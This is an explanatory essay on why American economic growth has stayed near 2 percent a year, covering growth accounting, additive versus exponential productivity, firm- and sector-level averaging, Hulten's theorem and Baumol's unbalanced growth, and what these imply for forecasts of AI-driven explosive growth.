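# Why aggregate economic growth is so steady, and what that implies for AI takeoff forecasts

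## The record of steady growth and the meaning of an AI takeoff

Economic growth is usually measured as the rise in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. In the United States, GDP per person after inflation has grown at a roughly steady pace of about 2 percent a year since 1870, even as electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet spread through the economy. Some people who build artificial intelligence expect it to push growth to 10 percent a year, or 30. Many economists doubt that, largely because of this history. Whether the history justifies their doubt depends on what kept growth so steady, and on whether the same causes would still operate if software and robots could do most of the work that people do now.

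### How economists measure growth

A country's GDP can rise because the country makes more or because prices go up. To remove the effect of prices, statisticians calculate real GDP, which values the output of different years at constant prices. Aggregate growth is the yearly percentage rise in real GDP, often measured per person.

Charts of real GDP nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which equal vertical distances represent equal percentage changes. The distance from $2,000 to $4,000 is the same as the distance from $32,000 to $64,000. Anything that grows by a constant percentage each year appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth.

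An economy grows partly by adding workers and machines. In the 1950s, Robert Solow and others worked out how to separate that part of growth from the rest. In the standard formula, output Y equals A × K^α × H^(1−α), where K is capital (machines, buildings, software), H is labor adjusted for skill, and α is capital's share of income, often about a third. A is total factor productivity, or TFP, and its growth is whatever output growth remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labor. If capital grows by 3 percent, labor by 1 percent and output by 3 percent, then with α at one third the inputs account for about 1.7 points, and TFP growth is the other 1.3. TFP growth includes the effects of new technology and better organization, along with any errors in measuring output, capital and labor. The economist Moses Abramovitz called this residual a "measure of our ignorance".

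The elasticity of substitution, written σ, matters more for arguments about AI than for describing the past. It measures how readily buyers or producers switch between two inputs when relative prices change. It equals the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities they use, divided by the percentage change in relative price. Suppose computing becomes half as expensive compared with labor. If σ is 2, firms use four times as much computing per hour of labor, and spending on computing doubles relative to spending on labor. If σ is 0.5, they use only about 1.4 times as much, and relative spending on computing falls by nearly 30 percent. Inputs with σ above 1 are called substitutes, and inputs with σ below 1 are called complements. When σ is exactly 1, each input's cost share (its fraction of total spending) stays constant, which the TFP formula above assumes for capital and labor.

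When σ is below 1, an input that becomes very cheap accounts for little of the total, and the expensive inputs determine how fast output grows. A bottleneck task is one that output needs and that improves slowly. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such tasks "weak links".

### The American record since 1870

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford and the first of that pair, has spent three decades publishing versions of a chart that plots American income per person on a logarithmic scale, with a straight line through it. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2016) puts income per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, both in 2009 dollars, a nearly 17-fold rise. Growth averaged 2.03 percent a year from 1870 to 2007. The averages for shorter periods vary, but all are close to that figure.

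| Period | Growth in real GDP per person, percent a year | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.76 | Electrification, the early car industry |
| 1929–1950 | about 2.4 | Depression, war, recovery |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50 | Postwar boom |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82 | Productivity slowdown |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55 | Spread of computers and the internet |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72 | Slower growth after the dot-com boom |

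The figures are Jones's, except the rate for 1929–1950, which is calculated from the averages for 1929–2007 and 1950–2007. The 1929–1950 row averages over the largest swing in the series. Income per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years during the Depression, but by 1939 it was passing its earlier peak. The war and its aftermath then raised the average for the two decades to the high end of the range.

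Growth in output per hour varies more than growth in income per person. In American private business, output per hour grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.6 percent from 1973 to 1995, and by 3.0 percent in the late 1990s. Growth was 2.7 percent from 2000 to 2007 and then fell to 1.7 percent in the years to 2013, which include the Great Recession. TFP accounts for nearly all of these changes. Its contribution fell from 3.2 points a year before 1973 to about 0.8 after, and rose to 2.3 in the late 1990s, while capital and skills contributed about as much as before or slightly more. Jones noted that economists still disagree about what caused the 1973 slowdown.

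The recovery did not last. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) reports that TFP in private business grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and by 0.6 percent from 2003 to 2022. (These numbers are lower than the ones just given partly because the earlier accounting also credits TFP with the extra capital it brings about.) TFP growth fell more in manufacturing, from 1.6 percent a year to 0.4. Statisticians measure factory output comparatively well, so this counts against a popular explanation for the slowdown, that GDP misses the value of free services such as online search. Growth in output per hour has also slowed. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, puts it at 2.3 percent a year for 1947 to 2007 and 1.6 percent since.

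### How steady is steady?

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of American income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is too high by about 5 percent of GDP, because growth slowed slightly, from 1.81 percent a year before 1929 to 1.75 percent after. The years between 1929 and 1987 included a depression, a world war, and the introduction of the interstate highways and the transistor.

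The result is striking, but it depends partly on the data available at the time and on the dates used. In the series Jones used in 2016, growth was 1.76 percent a year before 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. Compounded over 78 years, that difference made Americans in 2007 more than 40 percent richer than the older rate would have. On a logarithmic chart that runs from $2,000 to $64,000, a gap of that size takes up only about a tenth of the height and is easy to miss. The main caution about the famous straight line is that a logarithmic chart of 150 years clearly shows a change from 2 percent growth to 10 but can hide a change from 2 percent to 2.5, which would still matter a great deal to anyone living through it. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) likewise describes the constant trend as "only an approximation".

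Formal tests have the same weakness. In the 1995 paper, Jones looked for a drift in the growth rate over time and found almost none. A test for a shift in average growth at the single most likely date gave a statistic of 2.14, below the 6.17 needed for significance. Growth that strayed from its average also came back quickly, with only about a quarter of a deviation carrying over into the next year. These results fit a constant average, but yearly growth is so noisy that the tests could easily have missed a real change. Jones estimated that average growth rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.69 to +1.88. Growth could have doubled between the two periods and this test might not have caught it. The stronger evidence for steadiness is how close the level of income stayed to its old path.

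The more important finding in that paper is that growth rates did not rise as the endogenous growth models then in fashion predicted. These models implied that a lasting increase in investment, education or research would permanently raise the growth rate. Most of these things did increase substantially. The average American adult had 9.3 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.6 in 1986. The number of scientists and engineers in research grew exponentially. Across the rich countries, trade opened up and spending on equipment rose as a share of GDP. Yet growth rates stayed flat or fell. Jones concluded that either nothing since 1880 had had a large and lasting effect on the American growth rate, or the effects had "miraculously" canceled out. The estimated boost to growth from investment lasted only eight to ten years. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) extends the comparison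 into this century and finds the same pattern, with research effort multiplying since the 1930s while TFP growth stayed level or fell.

The growth rate changed little even though people put more and more effort into the things that should have raised it. A forecaster therefore has to do more than extend the trend, and ask what offset that extra effort and whether it would offset the effort of machines too.

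### Constant percentages or constant amounts

There is a serious case that even the 2 percent description is wrong for productivity. Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, proposed in *Additive Growth* (2022) that TFP rises by a constant amount each year and not by a constant percentage. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, have since tested the idea at length. (This Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve, a different economist from Charles Jones.)

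If American TFP is set at 1 in 1947, then on the additive account it rises by about 0.025 every year. That is growth of 2.5 percent at first, 1.25 percent after forty years, when TFP has reached 2, and 1 percent after sixty years, which is about what the statistics show. The slowdown that has puzzled economists since the 1970s then needs no separate explanation, because the yearly increase never shrank. If the increase stays the same size, TFP growth will fall to about 0.7 percent by 2047.

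Telling exponential growth from additive growth requires long data series. If both paths start at 1 and initially grow at 2 percent a year, after ten years the exponential path reaches 1.22 and the additive path 1.20, a gap that ordinary noise can hide. After forty years they reach 2.23 and 1.80. Jones and colleagues repeatedly forecast American TFP ten years ahead with both models, using data from 1890 to 2022, and compared the forecasts with what happened. They began with 90 percent confidence in the exponential model and ended with almost all the weight on the additive one. In a panel of 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year errors were 30 to 60 percent larger than the additive model's. Professional forecasters also seem to expect increases of roughly constant size, even though textbooks teach exponential growth.

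The additive model failed to predict a past jump in growth, which matters for forecasts about AI. Around 1930, the yearly step in American TFP grew to more than three times its earlier size. Neither the additive nor the exponential model predicted this, and both made forecasts for the 1950s that were far too low. Philippon's longer history has two more such jumps, in the late 1600s and the early 1800s. A series of straight segments, each steeper than the last, looks much like an exponential curve. A commenter in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* argues that exponentials do better on longer-run data in a fair comparison, and that the straight line's advantage in recent decades comes from how the noise is modeled. The 2026 paper partly answers this, since its result holds under several other noise models and when the trend is allowed to break.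 But it doesn't settle the long-run question, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject a curve that bends upward only gently.

My reading of the dispute would not matter much to a forecast of explosive growth, which is far outside either model, but it does matter for the baseline. If the additive model is right, productivity growth without AI will keep falling. An AI boom that only returned it to its postwar rate would then have a large effect, although the 150-year chart would look as if nothing had happened.

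### The frontier and countries catching up

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, the usual stand-in for the frontier, which is the group of richest countries at any given time. Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, tested long series of GDP per person, most of them from rich countries. They found support for an unbroken trend only in the United States and Canada. In three other rich countries, income jumped to a new level and then kept growing at the old rate. In seven more rich countries and four Asian economies, the growth rate changed.

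When growth rates changed, they usually rose. Most of the 16 countries in Ben-David and Papell (1994), *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, grew steadily for decades before the Second World War, had a sudden drop in output, and then grew at roughly twice the old rate. Japan is the extreme case. Its average growth rate after 1950 was about 4 percentage points higher than in 1900–1929, though the rate declined slowly in later decades.

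In the 1995 paper, Charles Jones attributed this to recovery from the war, which had destroyed so much capital that each new factory or bridge brought a high return, an effect that faded as rebuilding finished. Recovery cannot be the whole explanation, because Ben-David and Papell found that growth stayed high even after countries had passed their prewar growth paths. Catching up explains more. A country well behind the frontier can adopt machines and methods that already exist elsewhere, which is faster than inventing them, until it runs out of things to copy.

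Japan, Korea and China show that very fast growth is possible for countries that can copy technology from more advanced economies. An economy at the frontier has no more advanced economy to copy from, so for it to grow that fast, AI would have to speed up the arrival of new technology or replace scarce labor outright.

### What counts as a takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The start and end of a takeoff are hard to define. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy sets the start at the point when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the end at the point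 when it could readily automate 100 percent. This defines a takeoff in capabilities, meaning what AI could do, whether or not any firm has put it to work.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. "Slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year. The test separates a world that gets a few years of extraordinary growth as warning from one that goes almost straight from ordinary growth to doubling every year. The research group AI Impacts checked the test against history in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) and found only two apparent cases of the abrupt pattern, both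 before 3000 BC, a period with thin records.

The same events can count as a takeoff under one definition but not the other. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. GDP may also be a poor measure of what people care about. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that technological progress could in principle speed up enormously with little change in measured real GDP growth.

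Explosive growth means growth far above anything seen in frontier economies. Writers on AI commonly set the threshold at 30 percent a year, a convention that no theory singles out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote of 30 percent "and beyond", while AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* uses the example of 20 percent a year for ten years. Either rate would be at least ten times the American norm.

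Percentages like these are hard to picture, so Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after 15 years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.3 |
| 4.7 percent | 15 years | 2.0 |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 4.2 |
| 15 percent | 5.0 years | 8.1 |
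| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 51 |

Most people misjudge the second row. Growth of 4.7 percent sounds like a good year, but 15 years of it doubles output, which takes 35 years at the usual rate. At the 30 percent rate in the bottom row, American income would grow 17-fold in about 11 years, a rise that took from 1870 to 2014. A forecast of 30 percent growth implies a change of that size in housing, food, transport and medicine as well as in software, unless spending moves toward the things AI makes abundant.

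None of the major technologies of the past 150 years caused a growth takeoff. Economists call them general-purpose technologies, because most sectors use them and they keep improving, and Jones has suggested that the arrival of a new one every few decades may have kept growth at 2 percent. AI could be the next one. But each earlier technology left people with a large share of the work, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate once machines can do the thinking as well. The past 150 years alone cannot settle this, because firms in that period could never buy labor as cheaply as electricity. But they do show several causes of steady growth, and we can ask whether each would still hold if machine labor were cheap.

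## How averaging over many firms and technologies smooths output

Aggregate growth is steady partly because some firms do well in any year while others lose a big customer or a factory, and much of this cancels out across a large economy. Similarly, if some technologies are always taking off while others mature, total output can climb smoothly even though no single technology does. But shocks cancel only when they are independent, so averaging would smooth an AI boom only if AI affected firms and sectors independently.

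### The square-root rule

Suppose an economy has N firms of equal size, and each firm's growth varies from year to year, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of v (roughly, its typical distance from the average). Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent shocks add up. Each firm makes 1/N of total output, so it adds v²/N² to the variance of total growth, and all N firms together add v²/N. The standard deviation of total growth is the square root of that, v/√N.

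*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) calculates how much this averaging would smooth output. Among the 100 largest American firms, growth in sales per employee has a standard deviation of about 12 percent a year. If the economy consisted of a million equal-sized firms that fluctuated this much independently, the standard deviation of total growth would be 12 percent divided by √1,000,000, or 0.012 percent. With a trend of 2 percent, growth would stay between about 1.97 and 2.03 percent in nearly every year, and recessions would almost never happen.

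Measured output volatility is around 1 percent, some eighty times larger than it would be if shocks to individual firms averaged out. The main candidates for why these shocks don't cancel are very large firms, supply chains, and shocks that affect the whole economy at once.

### Hulten's theorem and very large firms

When firms differ in size, we need to know how much one firm's gain adds to the whole economy. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that in a competitive economy a sector's productivity gain raises aggregate TFP by the size of the gain multiplied by the ratio of the sector's sales to GDP. The same formula works for firms. General Motors had sales equal to about 2.5 percent of American GDP in 1969, so a 10 percent productivity gain there would have raised aggregate TFP by about 0.25 percent.

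The weights add up to more than 1 because firms sell to each other as well as to households. When a steelmaker becomes more productive, the extra steel also lets carmakers build more cars. Total sales in the United States are roughly twice GDP, so if every firm became 1 percent more productive, economy-wide TFP would rise by about 2 percent.

Economists find the theorem surprising because, for small changes, the effect on total output doesn't depend on how complex the supply chain is or how easily buyers can find substitutes. David Baqaee, in an essay for the EconomicDynamics Research Agenda (2021), points out that American electricity producers and Walmart each have sales of about 3 percent of GDP. The same small productivity gain in either would therefore raise total output by about the same amount. Losing the power grid would be far worse than losing Walmart, but the theorem doesn't hold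 for changes that large.

The formula also shows why a boom in one industry rarely changes national growth much. An industry with sales equal to 3 percent of GDP would have to raise its productivity by a third in a single year to add one percentage point to growth, and spending tends to shift as productivity rises.

Gabaix used the theorem to show why independent shocks don't cancel out. Firm sizes in the United States roughly follow Zipf's law, under which firms ten times as large are about a tenth as common, so a few very large firms account for a large share of total sales. In his data, the 100 largest firms outside oil and finance had combined sales averaging 29 percent of GDP. When he simulated a million firms with sizes drawn from Zipf's law, aggregate volatility was 1.4 percent instead of 0.012 percent. Using the actual sales of American firms in 2008, he estimated volatility of 0.63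 percent for TFP, and 1.7 percent for GDP once hiring and investment respond.

His calculation assumes that a large firm is about as volatile, in percentage terms, as a small one. Walmart's stores, for example, share a head office, a logistics system and a strategy, so a mistake in any of these affects them all. If the stores were independent supermarkets, Walmart would become steadier with each one it added.

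Gabaix then tested the idea on data from 1952 to 2008. For each of the top 100 firms, he took the growth of sales per worker, subtracted the average for the group or for the firm's industry, and weighted the result by the firm's sales relative to GDP. Together, these firm-specific movements account for about a third of the year-to-year variation in US GDP growth. In 1970, for example, a ten-week strike cut General Motors' sales by 31 percent. This directly lowered GDP by about half a percentage point, in a year when growth was 3 points below average.

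Gabaix called these results provisional. If an industry-wide slump hits the biggest firm hardest, his method will wrongly attribute the slump to that firm. But his theory fits a pattern across countries. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) showed that shocks to large firms help explain why smaller economies, and those more open to trade, are more volatile. In 2000, Nokia alone contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's growth. American growth is steady partly because the country is so large.

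### Supply chains and sectors that move together

The square-root rule also doesn't account for firms buying from each other. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) shows when this matters. Independent shocks average out at the square-root rate if no sector buys from any other, and also if every sector buys equally from all the others, so links alone don't slow the averaging. But if one sector supplies all the others, its shocks spread through the whole economy, and adding more sectors doesn't average them out.

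The American economy is closer to the single-supplier case. Acemoglu and his co-authors estimated from the trade among 474 industries in 1997 that volatility falls more slowly than 1/n^0.15, where n is the number of sectors. At that rate, dividing an economy into a hundred times as many sectors would cut its volatility by half at most, compared with tenfold under the square-root rule.

Indirect links between firms matter too. In 2008 Ford's chief executive asked Congress to rescue his main rivals, General Motors and Chrysler, because the three companies shared so many suppliers and dealers that the collapse of either rival could have stopped Ford's production within days.

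Foerster, Sarte and Watson (2008), in *Sectoral vs. Aggregate Shocks*, doubt that big firms and supply chains explain most of the volatility. They studied American industrial production in 117 sectors from 1972 to 2007. Total output was about as volatile when they gave every sector equal weight, so large sectors were not the cause. The volatility came mainly from sectors rising and falling together. From 1984 to 2007, quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, and it would have been only 1.5 if the sectors had moved independently. The paper covers industries, not individual firms, so the result does not refute Gabaix, but it suggests that his mechanism explains only part of the volatility.

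Sectors can move together because they trade with each other or because something affects all of them, such as a change in interest rates. An earlier version of *Sectoral versus Aggregate Shocks* (Foerster, Sarte and Watson, 2011) used a model of the supply network to remove the effect of trade between sectors. It found that sector-specific shocks explained only about 12 percent of the variation before 1984 and 30 percent afterwards. In the published version, the later figure is half.

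The volatility of industrial production fell by about half after 1984. Common shocks shrank while sector-specific shocks stayed about the same size, so averaging explains little of the decline.

### Technologies that start at different times

Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, once asked why American GDP looks "weirdly smooth" on a logarithmic chart. Artir, who writes the blog Nintil, answered in a 2018 essay by comparing a technology to a mine. People extract little at first, then a great deal, then less and less as the mine runs out. The total extracted follows an S-shaped curve, and the technology's yearly contribution to growth rises and then falls.

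Progress continues because people keep finding new sources of improvement as old ones run out. The cost of reading DNA had been falling for years when new methods made it plunge between 2007 and 2010, and Artir could fit its rate of decline with two overlapping humps. Forecasts of peak oil were wrong for a similar reason. Each oil field ran down as predicted, but fracking opened up new ones. If many technologies each add a hump of growth, starting at scattered dates, the total growth rate can be nearly constant.

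As a simplified example of how much arrival dates matter, suppose that 300 technologies arrive over 150 years, and each raises output by 1 percent in total, in equal steps over 30 years. Together they raise output about twentyfold, close to the 17-fold rise in American income per person since 1870.

| When the technologies start | Resulting growth, once the process is under way |
|---|---|
| Two every year | 2 percent every year |
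| Random dates, averaging two a year | 2 percent on average, usually within about 0.3 points of it |
| Random dates, but a tenth as many technologies, each ten times as large | 2 percent on average, usually within about 0.8 points of it |
| All in the same year | About 10 percent for 30 years, then nothing |

The table applies the square-root rule to technologies. With random starting dates, about 60 small technologies are in progress at any time, and their number varies little. With large technologies, only about six are in progress, and growth is much bumpier. The last row changes only the starting dates. With a true S-curve, growth in that row would rise to a peak well above 10 percent and then fade.

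Artir reached the same conclusion without numbers. Innovations that arrive at random dates give smooth growth, those that arrive all at once give a single hump, and those that arrive in clusters give uneven growth. TFP growth has varied a good deal, which puts the real economy somewhere in between. The explanation is plausible, but S-curves are easier to fit to the past than to use for forecasting. When Artir fitted one to the history of computing costs using only the data available at earlier dates, the predicted ceiling kept changing.

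Historical evidence suggests that growth had many sources even while a major new technology was spreading. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, estimated TFP growth in 38 American sectors from 1899 to 1941, the period of electrification. A few clusters of "great inventions", electricity among them, accounted for just under 40 percent of the total. Much of the rest came from sectors such as construction, farming and food. An earlier version of the paper, *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, rejects the idea of a "yeast process", in which one dominant technology raises productivity across the whole economy.

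Still, 40 percent is a large share to come from a few clusters, and Bakker and colleagues put it as high as 55 percent in the 1930s when they included spillovers between sectors. Electricity affected more of the economy than one independent technology among hundreds would, but it did not lift everything at once.

### What averaging leaves untouched

A firm's growth in a given year can be split into a trend, a common shock that all firms share, and a shock of its own. Averaging over N equal firms divides the variance of the firms' own shocks by N, but leaves the trend and the common shock unchanged. If the common shock has a standard deviation of 1 percent, the standard deviation of total growth will be at least 1 percent however many firms there are. And if every firm's trend rises from 2 percent to 10, the economy's trend does too.

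In the technology example, growth equals the number of technologies that arrive each year times the size of each. If AI doubled the number of new technologies, growth would eventually double and become smoother in relative terms, because more curves would overlap. Averaging explains why growth stays near its trend, but not why the trend is 2 percent.

Averaging does not keep trend growth constant. Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends*, found that trend growth in total American GDP fell by nearly 3 percentage points over the postwar period, a figure that includes the effect of slower growth in the number of workers. About three quarters of the long-run changes in trend growth came from causes specific to particular sectors, notably construction between 1950 and 1980 and durable goods after 2000. No sector made a steady and significant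 addition to trend growth over those seventy years. With a few dozen sectors and slumps that last for decades, a boom in one sector may not offset a slump in another.

### Whether AI is a common shock

The effects of AI would mostly cancel if it helped some firms and hurt others at random, but if it raises productivity in most sectors at around the same time, averaging will not prevent a boom, however many firms there are.

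AI use varies widely across sectors. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), as of early May, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, about 14 percent in retail, and 19.8 percent across all businesses.

But AI use is rising in many places at once. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the same survey, shows the share for all businesses rising from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, and the share in health care rising from 18.1 to 27.6 percent. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison charted the survey by firm size and found use rising in every group, reaching 40.7 percent among firms with 250 or more employees.

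Counting firms also understates AI's reach, because the typical firm is tiny and Hulten's weights depend on sales. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Other surveys, with different samples and definitions, give higher numbers. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September.

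AI looks like a common shock that reaches sectors unevenly, which reduces its effect on total output but does not cancel it. Suppose AI raised output per worker by 10 percent at every firm that uses it and did nothing elsewhere. If those firms employed 32 percent of workers and were otherwise typical, total output would rise by about 3 percent. If each of those firms had instead gained or lost 10 percent at random, total output would barely have changed. As more firms adopted AI, the total gain would approach 10 percent.

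The weak point in this argument is the assumed 10 percent, because firms can use AI without gaining from it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected a productivity gain of 1.4 percent over the next three, or about half a point a year. Every firm could gain that much and the effect could still be hard to see on a 150-year chart. The executives were guessing, and they personally used AI for about an hour and a half a week, so their answers are better evidence about the recent past than about what AI will do.

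AI could also make the economy less diversified. Many firms in different sectors now rely on the same few AI developers, which moves the supply network toward the single-supplier pattern, in which averaging fails. A better model or an outage can affect customers in banking, medicine and retail in the same month. If AI also speeds up research in many fields at once, many technology curves would start close together, as in the last row of the table, and growth would rise for as long as they lasted.

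## Why fast-improving sectors lose weight in total growth

A sector can improve very quickly for decades and hardly raise total growth, even when no slump elsewhere offsets it. Total growth is an average of growth in each sector, weighted by the sector's share of current spending, and buyers often spend a smaller share of their money on whatever is getting cheaper. This shift in spending can lower the trend growth rate, whereas averaging over firms does not change it, so the shift matters more for forecasts of an AI boom.

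### How statisticians add up growth

Statisticians use prices to combine the output of different sectors, because tons of steel can't be added to haircuts. If an economy spends half its money on each of two sectors, and output grows by 10 percent in one and 1 percent in the other, total real growth is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5 percent. In general, total growth is s₁g₁ + s₂g₂, where each s is a sector's share of spending and each g is its growth rate. TFP growth adds up in the same way, with each sector weighted by its share of value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms). Hulten's weights use total sales and sum to more than 1, but they give the same total because any given improvement is a smaller percentage of a firm's whole output than of the value it adds.

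As the shares change, statisticians have to update the weights. Most rich countries now do this with an index, and the United States uses the Fisher index. Statisticians calculate growth between neighboring years at each year's prices, take the geometric mean of the two results, and link these yearly figures into a chain. Until 1996, American statisticians valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year, which gave too much weight to goods that had become much cheaper since the base year, such as computers, and overstated recent growth.

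### Relative prices and relative spending

How the shares change depends on σ. Economists usually work this out with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, in which σ is the same at all prices. For two goods that count equally, it is

Y = [½ Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the quantities of the two goods and Y is the total. Buyers get the most for their money when the last unit of each good adds to Y in proportion to its price. For this function, that means p₁/p₂ = (Y₁/Y₂)^(−1/σ), or, solving for quantities, Y₁/Y₂ = (p₁/p₂)^(−σ). Multiplying both sides by p₁/p₂ gives relative spending:

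p₁Y₁ / p₂Y₂ = (p₁/p₂)^(1−σ)

As goods get cheaper, spending on them falls if they are complements, because the exponent is positive, and rises if they are substitutes, because it is negative.

Now suppose productivity in the two-sector economy keeps growing by 10 percent a year in the fast sector and 1 percent in the slow one. If both sectors pay the same wage, and wages are their only cost, the fast sector's product gets 9 percent cheaper each year relative to the slow sector's. With σ at 0.5, relative spending on it falls half as fast, by 4.5 percent a year. After 30 years, buyers spend 26 cents on it for every dollar they spend on the slow sector's product. The fast sector's share of spending is then 21 percent, and total growth is 0.21 × 10 + 0.79 × 1, or about 2.9 percent. Workers move from the fast sector to the slow one, but since they earn the same wage in both, the move adds nothing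 to total growth.

| Years from the start | σ = 0.5: fast sector's share | σ = 0.5: total growth | σ = 1: total growth | σ = 2: fast sector's share | σ = 2: total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 39% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 71% | 7.4% |
| 30 | 21% | 2.9% | 5.5% | 94% | 9.4% |
| 60 | 6% | 1.6% | 5.5% | over 99% | 10.0% |

The rates in the table compound continuously. Over a long enough period, total growth approaches the slow sector's rate when σ is below 1 and the fast sector's rate when σ is above 1. At σ = 0.5, growth falls by only about a tenth of a percentage point a year at first. It averages 4.1 percent over the first 30 years, enough for output to more than triple. Real GDP data are so noisy that someone watching the first five years of such a boom could easily miss the slowdown.

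The slowdown would also disappear from the statistics if statisticians kept using year 0 prices. At those prices, the σ = 0.5 economy still grows by 5.5 percent in year 30, because the fast sector's product is valued as if it were still as scarce as it was at the start.

### Baumol's two sectors

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), William Baumol tried to explain why American cities kept running out of money. He divided the economy into a sector where output per hour grows steadily and one where it stays the same. Buyers don't care how much labor went into an air conditioner, but in teaching or live music, he wrote, "for all practical purposes the labor is itself the end product". A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of work, and audiences would object to performing it with less.

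Workers can change jobs, so wages in the two sectors rise together. Rising productivity offsets the higher wages in the fast sector but not in the slow one, so the cost of a concert or a school lesson rises without limit relative to that of manufactured goods, even if every orchestra and school is well run.

If buyers keep dividing their spending between the two sectors in the same proportions, the slow sector's output shrinks toward zero relative to the fast sector's. Baumol thought this was already happening to handmade furniture and to large houses that needed many servants. If buyers instead keep the proportions of output the same, perhaps with the help of subsidies, the slow sector needs a growing share of workers. Total growth is then r/(1 + Ke^(rt)), where r is the fast sector's productivity growth, t is time, and K is the initial ratio of slow-sector to fast-sector workers. This falls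 toward zero as t grows.

With fixed proportions, σ is 0. In the running example, growth would then fall toward 1 percent instead of zero, because the slow sector still improves by 1 percent a year. It would reach 1.6 percent after 30 years, compared with 60 years when σ is 0.5.

Baumol's result assumes that households buy the slow sector's output directly. If the slow sector instead sells to the fast one, as accountants and cleaners do to factories, moving workers into the slow sector need not reduce growth, as long as its own productivity is rising at all. This is because buyers of the finished product benefit from improvements in both sectors.

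### How growth can be steady while sectors shift

If spending has moved toward slow sectors for a century, why has growth stayed close to 2 percent? Ngai and Pissarides (2007), in *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth*, offer a way to reconcile the two, using a model with many consumption sectors whose TFP grows at different rates, along with sectors that make capital and intermediate goods. When the consumption goods are complements, the workers who make them gradually move to the sector with the slowest TFP growth, until almost all of them work there. But the shares of workers who make capital and intermediate goods stay constant. Total output, consumption and capital then grow at the same constant rate (balanced growth), which depends on productivity in making capital goods.

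This rate is constant partly because Ngai and Pissarides measure total output in units of capital goods. In the running example, total income grows by 10 percent every year if we divide it by the price of the fast sector's product, since an hour's wage buys 10 percent more of that product each year, but by only 1 percent if we divide it by the price of the slow sector's product. With σ at 0.5, growth measured by the Fisher index in the same economy falls from 5.5 percent at the start to 2.9 percent after 30 years and 1.6 percent after 60.

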